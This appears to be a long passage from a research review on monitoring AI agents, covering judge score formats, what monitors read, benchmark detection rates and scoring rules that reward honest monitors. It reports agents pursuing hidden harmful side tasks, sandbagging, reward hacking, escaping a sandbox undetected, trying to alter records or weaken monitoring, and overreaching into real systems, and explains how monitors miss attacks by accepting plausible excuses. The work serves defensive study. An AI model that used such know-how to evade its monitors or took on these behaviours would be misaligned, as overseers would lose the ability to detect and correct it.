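Letting the judge write its reasoning first creates a different problem. Once it has written "so this command is unsafe", the next token is almost certain to be "yes", even if the earlier reasoning was uncertain. Asking for a score from 1 to 10 avoids both problems because the answer itself gives the degree of suspicion.

### What a middle grade adds

A scale with three grades may not be a good compromise between a flag and a ten-point score. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six language models grade agents' tool calls as 0, 0.5 or 1, and compared the grades with those of a fixed program. When they converted every 0.5 to a 0 or a 1, agreement with the program rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, and the new ranking of the judges had almost no relation to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.03).

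Verma and colleagues conclude that the middle grade carries information and recommend keeping it. Their test is weak evidence for that, because they rounded each 0.5 toward the program's own grade, which a real monitoring system would not have. Every 0.5 therefore counted as correct, and the judges that gave it most often tended to gain the most. GPT-5.4 gave a 0.5 in 28% of its grades and gained 11.9 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 12% and gained 8.3.

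The judges also used the middle grade, 0.5, differently. In the two pairs of judges that Verma and colleagues examined closely, at least one judge gave a 0.5 in about 95% of disagreements. A threshold that suits one monitor may therefore be wrong for its replacement, even if both use the same scale.

Some judges often choose an end of the scale when the correct answer is in the middle. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested fact-checking judges that could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". On claims whose correct label was "conflicting", four judges chose "supports" or "refutes" 21% to 48% of the time, even though their instructions included three examples of the "conflicting" label. When two of the judges were asked separately about the claims they had got wrong, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of them.

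Training can also push a monitor's scores to the ends of its scale. Storf and colleagues trained one monitor on examples labelled only 1 or 10. With the most aggressive training setting, about 87% of its scores were soon 1 or 10, and it became much worse at ranking trajectories. Its answers then carried little more than one bit of information, even though it could still give ten different scores.

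Adding a third grade to pass and fail can help the people who maintain a monitor, because it can reveal changes that never alter a pass/fail verdict. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 5 and two harmless actions score 1 and 3. If a change in the agent's behaviour halves each score's distance from the cutoff, they become 3 and 4. Both actions still pass, so the monthly flag count stays the same even though the agent's behaviour has moved closer to the cutoff. If a "borderline" grade started at 3.5, the second action would now receive it.

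Cole proves that three grades are enough to rule out this kind of hidden change if the scores follow a bell curve. The share of scores above one cutoff, τ, reveals only (τ − μ)/σ, where μ is the average score and σ the spread, and many combinations of μ and σ give the same value. With two cutoffs, τ₁ and τ₂, that reveal z₁ and z₂, subtracting one equation from the other gives

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₂ − z₁),

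and μ follows.

In Cole's experiments, one judge scored answers to mathematics and science problems on seven criteria. Cole constructed 14 changes to the score distributions, one for each criterion on each of two test sets. None of the changes could be detected from pass/fail verdicts, but all 14 could be detected with three grades. The detection test used the exact score distributions before and after each change, which a real developer wouldn't have.

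Even a continuous score can't reveal every change. Cole shows that scores alone cannot distinguish an agent whose work has really improved from one that has learned to make its work look better on every criterion in the same proportions. Developers would need outside evidence, such as checking the work itself.

### Keeping the score inside

These results suggest an arrangement in which the monitor produces a score, and fixed software compares it with a threshold and passes on only the resulting flag. The developers can then set the threshold according to how harmful missed problems and false alarms would be, and a monitor that is poor at choosing its own threshold can still be useful.

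The software uses a threshold to reduce every score to one of two outcomes, so a dishonest monitor gains nothing from a graded scale as long as the scores never leave the software. The threshold doesn't have to be secret, because a monitor that doesn't know it can still force either outcome by giving the highest or lowest score. But neither the monitor nor the agent should be able to change the threshold.

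Xu describes a similar division of authority, in which judges reach a verdict and a separate controller decides whether it may leave the system.

Developers still need some information about the scores to choose the threshold. In the running example, a month of raw scores from 1 to 10 could carry up to 3.3 million bits. A table of how many actions received each score carries at most about 161 bits, which is less than a 256-bit encryption key and usually enough to see how many flags each threshold would produce.

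With only ten possible scores, there may be no threshold that gives the false positive rate the developers want. For example, if 0.4% of harmless actions score 8 or more and 3% score 7 or more, no whole-number threshold gives a rate of 1%. Software can reach 1% by flagging every action that scores 8 or more and a random 23% of those that score 7.

Developers can also choose the threshold using cases that people have labelled. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for a judge that decides whether answers to questions are correct. The judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below the threshold. Otherwise it searches the web, and if it is still unsure, it passes the case to a person. The method sets the threshold so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the judge's verdicts stays below a chosen limit.

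That guarantee would be of little use for an agent's monitor if it applied only to the overall error rate. In the running example, a monitor that always answered "safe" would be wrong about 0.01% of actions, below a limit of 1%, but would miss every harmful one. Developers would need to limit the share of harmful actions that the monitor misses, and they would need enough labelled harmful actions to measure that share.

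Adding "ask a person" gives the software three options, so its output needs up to log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as a false alarm and is always correct. With H = 1,000C, the software should pass actions whose probability of harm is below 0.01%, block those above 90%, and send the rest to a reviewer. The monitor can keep producing the same score, and only the software's rule has to change.

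### What to do with the monitor's reasoning

Many monitors write out their reasoning before giving a score, and it isn't clear how much this improves their verdicts. Verma and colleagues switched extended reasoning on and off in one judge and found that its agreement with the reference program changed by at most 0.3 percentage points across 24 comparisons. But the judge still wrote a sentence justifying each grade when extended reasoning was off, so the experiment did not test a judge that gives only a grade.

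In Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, the second stage, which uses reasoning, removed most of the first stage's false alarms. But it also checked each blocked action a second time, which might have helped even without the reasoning. Storf and colleagues' comparison of formats doesn't settle whether reasoning helps, because they report suppressing the monitors' reasoning, but the instructions they print ask for a written analysis before the answer.

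If reasoning does help, the monitor can write it without anyone reading it. Deleting the text as soon as the software has extracted the score gives the strongest protection against manipulation, but it also makes mistakes much harder to understand. Storf and colleagues learned from their monitors' reasoning that successful detections often relied on noticing unnecessarily complicated code, and that monitors missed some cases because they accepted a plausible technical excuse.

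Passing the text on with each flag would help reviewers, who often need reasons, but it would give up the protection of a short answer.

One compromise is to store the monitor's reasoning where neither the agent nor the reviewers can read it. Software could release it only after the decision is final, and only for a random sample of actions and for verdicts that other evidence has shown to be wrong. The people who then read it should have no say over the actions it describes. Random selection would stop the monitor from choosing which passages they see, but the monitor could still write every passage with those readers in mind.

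Even an honest monitor's explanation might not show how it reached its score. Storf and colleagues withheld the agents' private reasoning from their monitors partly because models' explanations don't always match how they made their decisions, and the same caution applies to a monitor's own explanations. Developers can use a monitor's explanation to find possible faults, then test for them by changing the suspect detail in a trajectory and checking whether the score changes.

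## What the monitor is shown and how well it detects harmful actions

A monitor that outputs only one bit may still read a hundred pages first, and the agent it is watching may have written most of them. The short output limits how the monitor can influence its readers, but it doesn't stop the agent from misleading the monitor. For example, the agent's text could cause the monitor to mistake a theft for routine maintenance and output "safe".

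Developers therefore also have to choose what the monitor reads. They can show it the agent's actions and their results, the reasoning the agent wrote before acting, or the agent's activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Developers also have to choose a kind of monitor. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model given written instructions on what to look for. Developers can rewrite the instructions in minutes, and the model can follow a long and unfamiliar run, but every check takes time and money. A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It is usually smaller and faster, but it may miss kinds of harm that its examples didn't cover. A probe is a far smaller classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of text.

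### Actions and their results

An agent can lie about its intentions, but it has to run commands to do real damage. Storf and colleagues, whose comparison of answer formats favoured a ten-point score, built prompted monitors and showed them only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the tools' outputs. They withheld the agents' reasoning partly because future agents may not write theirs out.

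Real examples of scheming were scarce because today's models rarely scheme unprompted, so Storf and colleagues had AI models write 2,000 trajectories, half of them showing scheming. For 1,000 of the trajectories, one model wrote the whole run and revised it until a second model rated it realistic. For the other 1,000, one model played the agent while another made up the results of its commands. They then tried 15 sets of instructions on each of three monitor models and kept the combinations that did best.

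They tested those monitors on 7,500 trajectories from five software environments, where GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran real code. In the harmful half, the agent also had a secret side task, such as adding a hidden administrator account. A program checked whether the side task had succeeded, so the labels didn't depend on an AI's opinion. The monitors chosen on the two sets of synthetic data reached partial AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.866, which means they caught about 86% of the harmful trajectories on average over false positive rates from 0 to 20%.

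That is a good result for monitors tuned only on invented examples, but it is hard to tell from it how well they would work in daily use. A false positive rate of 20% would mean 200,000 false alarms a month in the running example, and at a false positive rate of 1% the monitors' true positive rate would be lower than the average. The test also left out the 49% of runs in which an agent had a side task but didn't complete it, although a monitor in daily use would have to judge failed attempts too.

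Heavier tuning did not reliably improve the monitors. Revising the instructions by hand helped significantly on one of the two synthetic sets, while automatic optimisation either didn't help or made the monitors worse. Fine-tuning an open model, Kimi K2.6, was not significantly better than choosing good instructions for it. Even a monitor tuned on 1,000 separate trajectories from the test environments reached only 0.81, so unrealistic training data probably wasn't the main obstacle. Storf and colleagues suspect a more general limit on monitors that see an agent only from the outside.

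How much actions reveal also depends on the task. In *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026), a monitor given only tool calls did little better than chance on SHADE-Arena, a set of agent tasks with hidden harmful goals. It did usefully better on CUA-SHADE-Arena, where agents' low-level commands show the risky step directly. Storf and colleagues also included SHADE-Arena among their five test environments, but their monitors received the tools' outputs as well, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

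### Judging before the harmful step

A monitor that reads a finished run can report harm but can't prevent it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions before they happen. It has 1,000 AI-written trajectories in pairs, in which an agent does the same task either honestly or with a hidden aim. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, an agent handling PhD admissions publishes the criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses which applicants would suit which staff. Each step is normal, but together they make it easier to favour certain applicants.

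The measure is F1, which combines the true positive rate r with precision p, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

| Judge | Kind | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 0.907 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompted model | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted model | 0.815 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with a probe | Probe | 0.774 |
| Always answering "unethical" | | 0.667 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | Trained classifier | 0.175 to 0.261 |

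The score in the row for always answering "unethical" follows from the formula, because half the trajectories are unethical, which makes r 1 and p 1/2. The smallest prompted model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, which suggests that it flagged nearly everything. The trained classifiers scored much lower because they flagged so little. They were trained on openly harmful text, and these trajectories contain none. The human score is slightly inflated because the researchers left out annotators who scored below 0.3.

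A monitor with a higher F1 on a balanced test can also be worse in real use. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical trajectories but raised almost no false alarms. Gemma missed only 14%, but its precision was 35% when 8% of trajectories were unethical, which implies a false positive rate of about 14%. If one trajectory in 10,000 were unethical, as in the running example, only about one in 1,600 of Gemma's flags would be correct. A developer would be much better off with GPT-5.4, despite its lower F1.

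In *PreAct-Bench*, reasoning before answering lowered the average F1 of every Qwen3 model tested. For the 8B model, the published figures imply that reasoning cut the false positive rate from about 7% to 1% but also cut the true positive rate from 68% to 56%, a trade-off that could be worthwhile when harm is rare. The 30B model got worse, as its true positive rate fell from 73% to 48% while its false positive rate stayed below 1%. When the reasoning models missed harmful cases, it was mostly because they judged each step in isolation or accepted a procedure because it looked official.

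### Weaker monitors watching stronger agents

A developer that distrusts its newest model may prefer to have an older, weaker model monitor it. Ben-Levi and colleagues tested six cheap monitor models on 1,037 trajectories in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, did system administration while secretly pursuing a harmful side task. The benchmark's makers selected and revised the attacks to be hard to detect, and removed the agent's reasoning from the trajectories. At a 5% false positive rate, the best monitor caught 51.8% of the attacks.

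The monitors had help reaching even that figure. One model first picked out the suspicious steps, and a second judged only those. Ordinary software also added hints to the record. It linked a step that wrote a file to a later step that ran it, searched for exposed passwords and known danger signs, and compared each effect with a list of what the task allowed. The hints raised the share of attacks caught by five of the six monitors, by up to 19 percentage points.

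Claude Opus 5 sorted 1,200 of the failures that occurred without hints. The monitor missed the harmful act entirely in 621 cases and noticed only part of it in 34. In the other 545 (45%), it noticed the harmful behaviour but judged it wrongly. It described the behaviour but accepted an innocent explanation in 273 of these cases, and recognised the attack but gave it too low a score in 272.

Strengthening the second model, which judges, helped far more than strengthening the first, which searches. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with a better model as the judge closed 84% or 91% of the AUROC gap between using GPT-4.1-mini in both roles and using the better model in both, depending on the replacement. The same replacements in the searching role closed 21% of the gap or none of it. Because the judge reads only a few selected steps, using a stronger model there also takes fairly little compute. The developer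 would still have to trust that model.

### Withholding the agent's own words

One defence against an agent's innocent explanations is to remove them before the monitor reads the record. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode, with a checker it calls "reasoning-blind by design". The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but software strips out the agent's own messages and the outputs of its tools. Besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* explains that removing the agent's messages stops it from winning approval with an invented justification. Tool outputs can contain text that strangers have planted to mislead any AI that reads it, so a separate probe screens them.

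Chrome's browsing agent has a similar checker, the User Alignment Critic. Google shows it only metadata about a proposed action, not unfiltered web content, so that a hostile page cannot influence it directly. The checker approves the action if it serves the user's goal and otherwise rejects it. After a rejection, it also gives feedback to the agent's planning model, so the agent receives more than a yes-or-no answer.

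Withholding text also removes useful evidence. A monitor that can't see tool outputs may be unable to distinguish an agent deleting a folder it made a minute ago from one deleting the user's only copy of something. Some of the agent's words also remain visible, because commands contain comments and file names. These sometimes reveal what an agent is trying to do. Storf and colleagues' monitors caught some agents whose code comments mentioned making their behaviour "subtle".

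The blog gu-log (2026) sets out Anthropic's error rates for the single-token first stage and for the whole system:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: false positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions: share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

So the second stage approves some harmful actions that the first stage had caught. In the running example, where 100 of a million actions are harmful, it would prevent about 81,000 false alarms but let through about 10 more harmful actions. This is worthwhile if missing a harmful action is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 10,000 times as bad.

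An outside test gave a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in 128 scenarios where it was unclear how much the user had authorised. Some of those actions never reached the checker, so it could not flag them. Unclear permissions are also a harder test than plainly dangerous commands.

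People reviewing the same commands don't necessarily do better than a monitor. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of those. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

### The agent's written reasoning

Many actions can be either innocent or harmful. An agent that copies a customer database may be making a backup or preparing to leak it, and its written reasoning, or chain of thought, may show which. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommended that developers monitor this reasoning alongside existing safety methods, but warned that doing so might not remain possible.

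OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the agent's reasoning outperform actions-only monitors in practical settings, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller agent that reasons for longer can match a larger agent's ability while being easier to monitor, so a developer could run the smaller agent instead, though this takes more computation in total. A weak monitor benefited more from extra computing time when it could see the reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies also improved monitoring.

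Monitoring an agent's reasoning depends on the agent writing down what matters. It may do so because it can't solve the task otherwise, or because it tends to. That tendency can easily weaken. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) shows that training models to adopt personas a developer might consider harmless made their reasoning less informative to monitors, although nothing in the training taught them to hide anything.

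*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues against relying on a model to reveal its plans whenever a task is too hard to do without writing. It replaces the simple division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning with several levels of necessity. It also separates the question of why an agent did something from whether its output has some property. Written reasoning matters most for the first question. For example, an agent that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities may give the same wrong answers as one that lacks them.

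### Activations

A probe doesn't need the agent to write anything down. If h is the list of activations at some point in a run, a simple probe multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results,

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d,

then raises a flag if the total is above a threshold. One way to choose the weights is the difference in means. Developers average the activations over examples of misbehaviour and over examples of good behaviour, and subtract the second average from the first.

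*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used probes of this kind to detect reward hacking in coding agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The researchers found that the probes could easily detect it. They also used the same activations to steer agents away from reward hacking, and steering methods derived from coding tasks reduced it in ordinary language tasks too.

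A simple probe is just a weighted sum, with no aims or ability to plan, so it largely avoids the risk of a dishonest monitor. But its input comes from inside the distrusted agent. The researchers leave tests on models trained to deceive or to evade probes to future work, so their results apply only to agents that aren't trying to defeat the probe.

Probes also need examples to learn from, and the next kind of misbehaviour may not resemble them. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests a mild version of this problem. It fine-tunes three small open models on data with different proportions of reward hacking, trains its monitor only on the 0% and 100% versions, and applies it to versions with 5%, 10%, 50% and 90%. It compares the monitor's results with GPT-4o's verdicts on the models' outputs, though those verdicts can also be wrong. *Designing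 Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a harder test. Its main probe learns from data outside the task in which the agent can cheat, with a threshold set at a 5% false positive rate on separate examples. The competing language-model judge gets a task description that doesn't mention the loophole. Both restrictions are realistic, because developers who knew about a loophole would usually close it.

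A probe scored 0.774 on *PreAct-Bench* using the activations of a Llama model that was reading trajectories written by another model. The probe had the same evidence as a prompted monitor, and a newer, smaller prompted model did better. The probe's score is therefore weak evidence of what an agent's own activations might reveal.

### Which inputs are becoming less reliable

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organisation that tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

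Written reasoning is becoming less useful to monitors for two reasons. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests of this ability used only explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out by themselves.

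OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links ordinary progress to models doing more without writing out their reasoning and having more control over what they write. Better text prediction and certain changes of architecture can lead to the first, while reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated text can lead to the second. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect proxies, but still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

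In another of the institute's tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate for a newer model, code-named DERWENT, was 32%.

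The 45% figure covers only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 did not refuse. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. The figure is not the monitor's miss rate, because it also depends on the model's skill at escaping. It would rise if models became better at escaping while the monitor stayed equally good, though a developer relying on an actions-only monitor would still face more undetected escapes in that case. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and the institute still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

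Developers report similar changes. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports that monitors are markedly less able to use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Some OpenAI agents tried to alter their own records or weaken internal monitoring. These attempts were visible in their reasoning, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

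These changes make probes more attractive, since a model that solves a problem without writing out its reasoning still has to compute activations. But running a probe requires access to the model's internals, so an outside company that rents the model can monitor only the model's actions and whatever reasoning the developer chooses to show.

### Instructed and unprompted misbehaviour

Most of these detection rates come from tests on agents that researchers told to misbehave. This gives researchers many cases they know are harmful, so they can measure true positive rates and compare monitors on the same material. The tests reveal real weaknesses in monitors that fail them, but passing shows only that a monitor catches attacks like those in the test.

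UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) shows that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending only on how the researchers had generated them. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, the monitor was a retired system built on GPT-5.4, and it read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions in 30 kinds of cloud-computing task. A developer that had tested only attacks generated with standard prompts would have expected its monitor to miss at most one attack in 200.

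Unprompted misbehaviour may also look different from misbehaviour assigned as a secret side task. In July 2026, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and no secret side task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

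Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A monitor searching that reasoning for a secret plan might find only a bad excuse for attacking. Storf and colleagues' definition of scheming requires both a conflicting goal and deliberate deception, and an agent that overreaches while doing its assigned task may not clearly show either. Its actions would still show that it had gone outside the task, which suggests asking monitors whether the agent's actions were authorised as well as whether it was deceptive.

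Anthropic's checker missed 17% of real overreaching actions but 5.7% of synthetic data leaks. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, so the gap can't be attributed to instructions alone. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Researchers can change the agent's environment instead of telling it to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes tests that make one such controlled change, then check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the agent's behaviour changed. The agent may still realise that it is in a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test that 凤凰网 describes, Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it.

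Ordinary use avoids that problem but doesn't show how many cases the monitor has missed. UK AISI used a monitor to look for unprompted cheating in its own evaluations, checked it against examples people had found by hand, and treats the counts as lower bounds. In one evaluation, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. Cases found without the monitor are the best material for testing it on unprompted misbehaviour, but developers have very few.

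## How a monitor can be rewarded for truthful answers and checked

A monitor may detect a harmful action and still have no incentive to flag it. Whether it flags the action depends partly on how its developers reward it in training. For instance, if they reward every "safe" that nobody complains about, the monitor can earn high rewards by always answering "safe". Developers need rewards that are highest when the monitor reports its honest judgement, and a way to check later that it does.

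### Rewarding a probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the outcome into a reward. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

Squared error gives a simple example. Let F be 1 if an action is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, let o be the probability of harm that the monitor reports, and let the reward be −(F − o)². If the monitor believes harm is 30% likely, its expected reward is

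−[0.3(1 − o)² + 0.7o²] = −(o − 0.3)² − 0.21.

The monitor's answer doesn't affect the 0.21, and the squared term is zero only when o is 0.3. An answer of 30% therefore earns −0.21 on average, compared with −0.25 for 50% and −0.30 for 0%.

Small changes to the formula can remove the monitor's incentive to answer truthfully. Suppose the reward were −|F − o|, the negative of the distance between the outcome F and the report o. A monitor that considered an action 30% likely to be harmful would then have an expected reward of −(0.3 + 0.4o), so it would do best by reporting 0%. It would also do best by reporting 0% for every other action it considered less than 50% likely to be harmful.

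A few-bit monitor must pick from a short list of values, and under the squared rule it does best by picking the one nearest its belief. If ten grades are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, chances of harm of 0.1% and 4% both get the lowest grade. The cost-based threshold can be as low as 0.1%, so most grades should stand for small probabilities.

The squared rule also gives the monitor little reason to be careful with small probabilities. A monitor that believes harm is 0.1% likely but reports 0.01% loses less than a millionth of a point on average. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives the logarithmic rule as another example, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Under that rule, the same understatement lowers the average reward by about 1,700 times as much. But a monitor that reports 0% and turns out to be wrong gets a reward of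 minus infinity, so developers would have to forbid reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

### Rewarding a yes or no

The obvious reward for a yes/no monitor is 1 point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. If harm has probability p, a flag earns p on average and "safe" earns 1 − p, so the monitor gets the most reward by flagging only when p is above 50%. In the running example, even flagged actions have on average only a 0.9% chance of being harmful, so a monitor that maximised this reward would hardly ever flag.

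Unequal rewards move the line. If a correct flag earns a points and a correct "safe" earns b, the monitor should flag when pa > (1 − p)b, which means

p > b / (a + b).

If a monitor earns 1,000 points for a correct flag, 1 point for a correct "safe" and nothing for a wrong answer, it earns the most on average by flagging whenever it puts the probability of a problem above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The reward therefore sets the same threshold as treating a missed problem as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

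*Informational Substitutes* proves that every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule. Developers could therefore ask a monitor for a probability, have software turn it into a flag, and reward the flag as above. That rule is proper but not strictly proper, so a monitor that believes harm is 30% likely loses nothing by reporting 90% if both are above the threshold for flagging.

The squared rule is an average of these yes/no rules over every possible line. Suppose software draws a line c uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and flags the action if the monitor's report, o, is above c. The monitor then gets a penalty of 2c for a false alarm or 2(1 − c) for a missed harm. The average penalty is o² if the action is harmless and (1 − o)² if it is harmful, which is the squared error. Only one line in a thousand falls below 0.1%, so the squared rule does little to encourage care in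 that range.

All of this assumes that the monitor's only incentive is its score. If it also gains something when a certain action goes ahead, it may accept a lower score to let that action through.

### Rewarding only hidden answers

The counterfactual oracle is meant to remove any gain from influencing readers. With some small probability, nobody ever sees the oracle's answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule, and gives the oracle its reward. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and its operators shut it down before they read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

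R = I_E × S(F, o),

where S is the scoring rule and I_E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. An answer that persuades its reader to release the oracle earns nothing, because every answer with a reader earns nothing. The oracle's best policy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the published prediction was 6, and 10.5 if it was 10.5. The network learned only from hidden predictions. Its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones, because it was still predicting the profit each company would have made without publication.

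In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) explains that a hidden answer is, in machine learning terms, one that the developers have picked at random as a training example. Dai adds that the oracle must not influence the correct answer it is scored against. For a monitor, this means that an investigator should decide whether an action was harmful before seeing whether the monitor flagged it.

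Dai also thought it wrong or misleading to call the design safe, because a hostile party might one day control the reward, and an oracle that expected this could serve that party in advance. A commenter, Alex Turner, objected that the scoring system is a physical machine, which a capable oracle might influence. Dai replied that developers would want an oracle that minimises its real error, not the error that the machine records. But the two kinds of oracle behave identically in training as long as neither can tamper with the machine, so developers can't use rewards alone to tell them apart.

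### The missing outcome

The counterfactual design works for predicting company profits because the company carries on whether or not anyone reads the prediction. But a monitor's verdict normally decides whether the action happens. If the verdict is hidden, it can't stop a harmful action. If the software instead holds every action whose verdict is hidden, nobody finds out what those actions would have done.

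If a developer hides 1% of the verdicts in the running example and lets those 10,000 actions through, about one of them will be harmful. The monitor would have had a 90% chance of stopping it. The developer gets one harmful example a month to learn from but accepts roughly one extra harmful action, which is not worthwhile if that action could be a disaster.

Scoring visible verdicts by what happens next is no better. An oracle's forecast can make itself come true. In an example from *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a prediction of falling prices leads people to sell, which lowers prices. A blocking monitor's predictions about a harmful action make themselves false. If it predicts damage, the software blocks the action and no damage follows, but if it predicts none, the action goes ahead and does damage. The monitor's reward therefore has to depend on what the action would have done if nothing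 had stopped it.

The same gap appears wherever a decision determines what the decision-maker later learns. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) calls this selective labels and gives the example of a bank that has to make a loan to see whether the applicant repays it. Learning theorists call a closely related problem apple tasting. In *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), a learner judges apples by appearance and has to taste one to find out whether it is good.

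Which of a monitor's answers a developer can check depends on what the developer does with flagged actions. If software blocks every flagged action, the developer can observe outcomes only for actions the monitor did not flag. If people review flagged activity afterwards, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes, they learn mainly whether the flags were correct and may never discover a harmful action that the monitor missed.

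Missing outcomes are less of a problem for yes/no verdicts than for scores. Suppose a flag always earns 0, while a "safe" verdict earns 1 point if the action turns out harmless and loses 1,000 points if it turns out harmful. If p is the probability of harm, the monitor should flag whenever 1,000p > 1 − p, so the threshold is again 1/1,001. The developer has to find out whether the actions that went ahead caused harm, but doesn't need to know whether the flagged actions were harmful.

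A score above the threshold can't be rewarded for accuracy in this way, because the software blocks the action and no outcome follows. The monitor gets no penalty for reporting 100% when its estimate is 5%. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) makes the general point that ordinary proper scoring rules don't produce truthful reports when the report affects which outcome is observed. For example, if developers used squared error and gave every blocked action a reward of 0, the monitor would flag everything, because 0 is the best score squared error allows.

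Research on decision markets, in which forecasts determine which action someone takes, offers a remedy. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the action with the best forecast can reward dishonest reports, and that giving every action some chance of being chosen can make honest reporting the best strategy. A monitor's developers could release a random 1% of flagged actions and multiply the resulting scores by 100 to make up for the 99% that nobody can score. In the running example, they would release about 101 actions a month, about one of them harmful, and give up 1% of the monitor's benefit. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes how to avoid such deliberate bad choices by scoring forecasts against an observable proxy for the missing outcome.

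### Substitutes for the missing outcome

Software can run a flagged action in an isolated copy of the files and services the agent was using, and record the result as a stand-in for what would really have happened. This works well for a command that deletes a database. It works less well for an email, because the harm depends on what the recipient does, or for a change to a program that will cause trouble only in six months.

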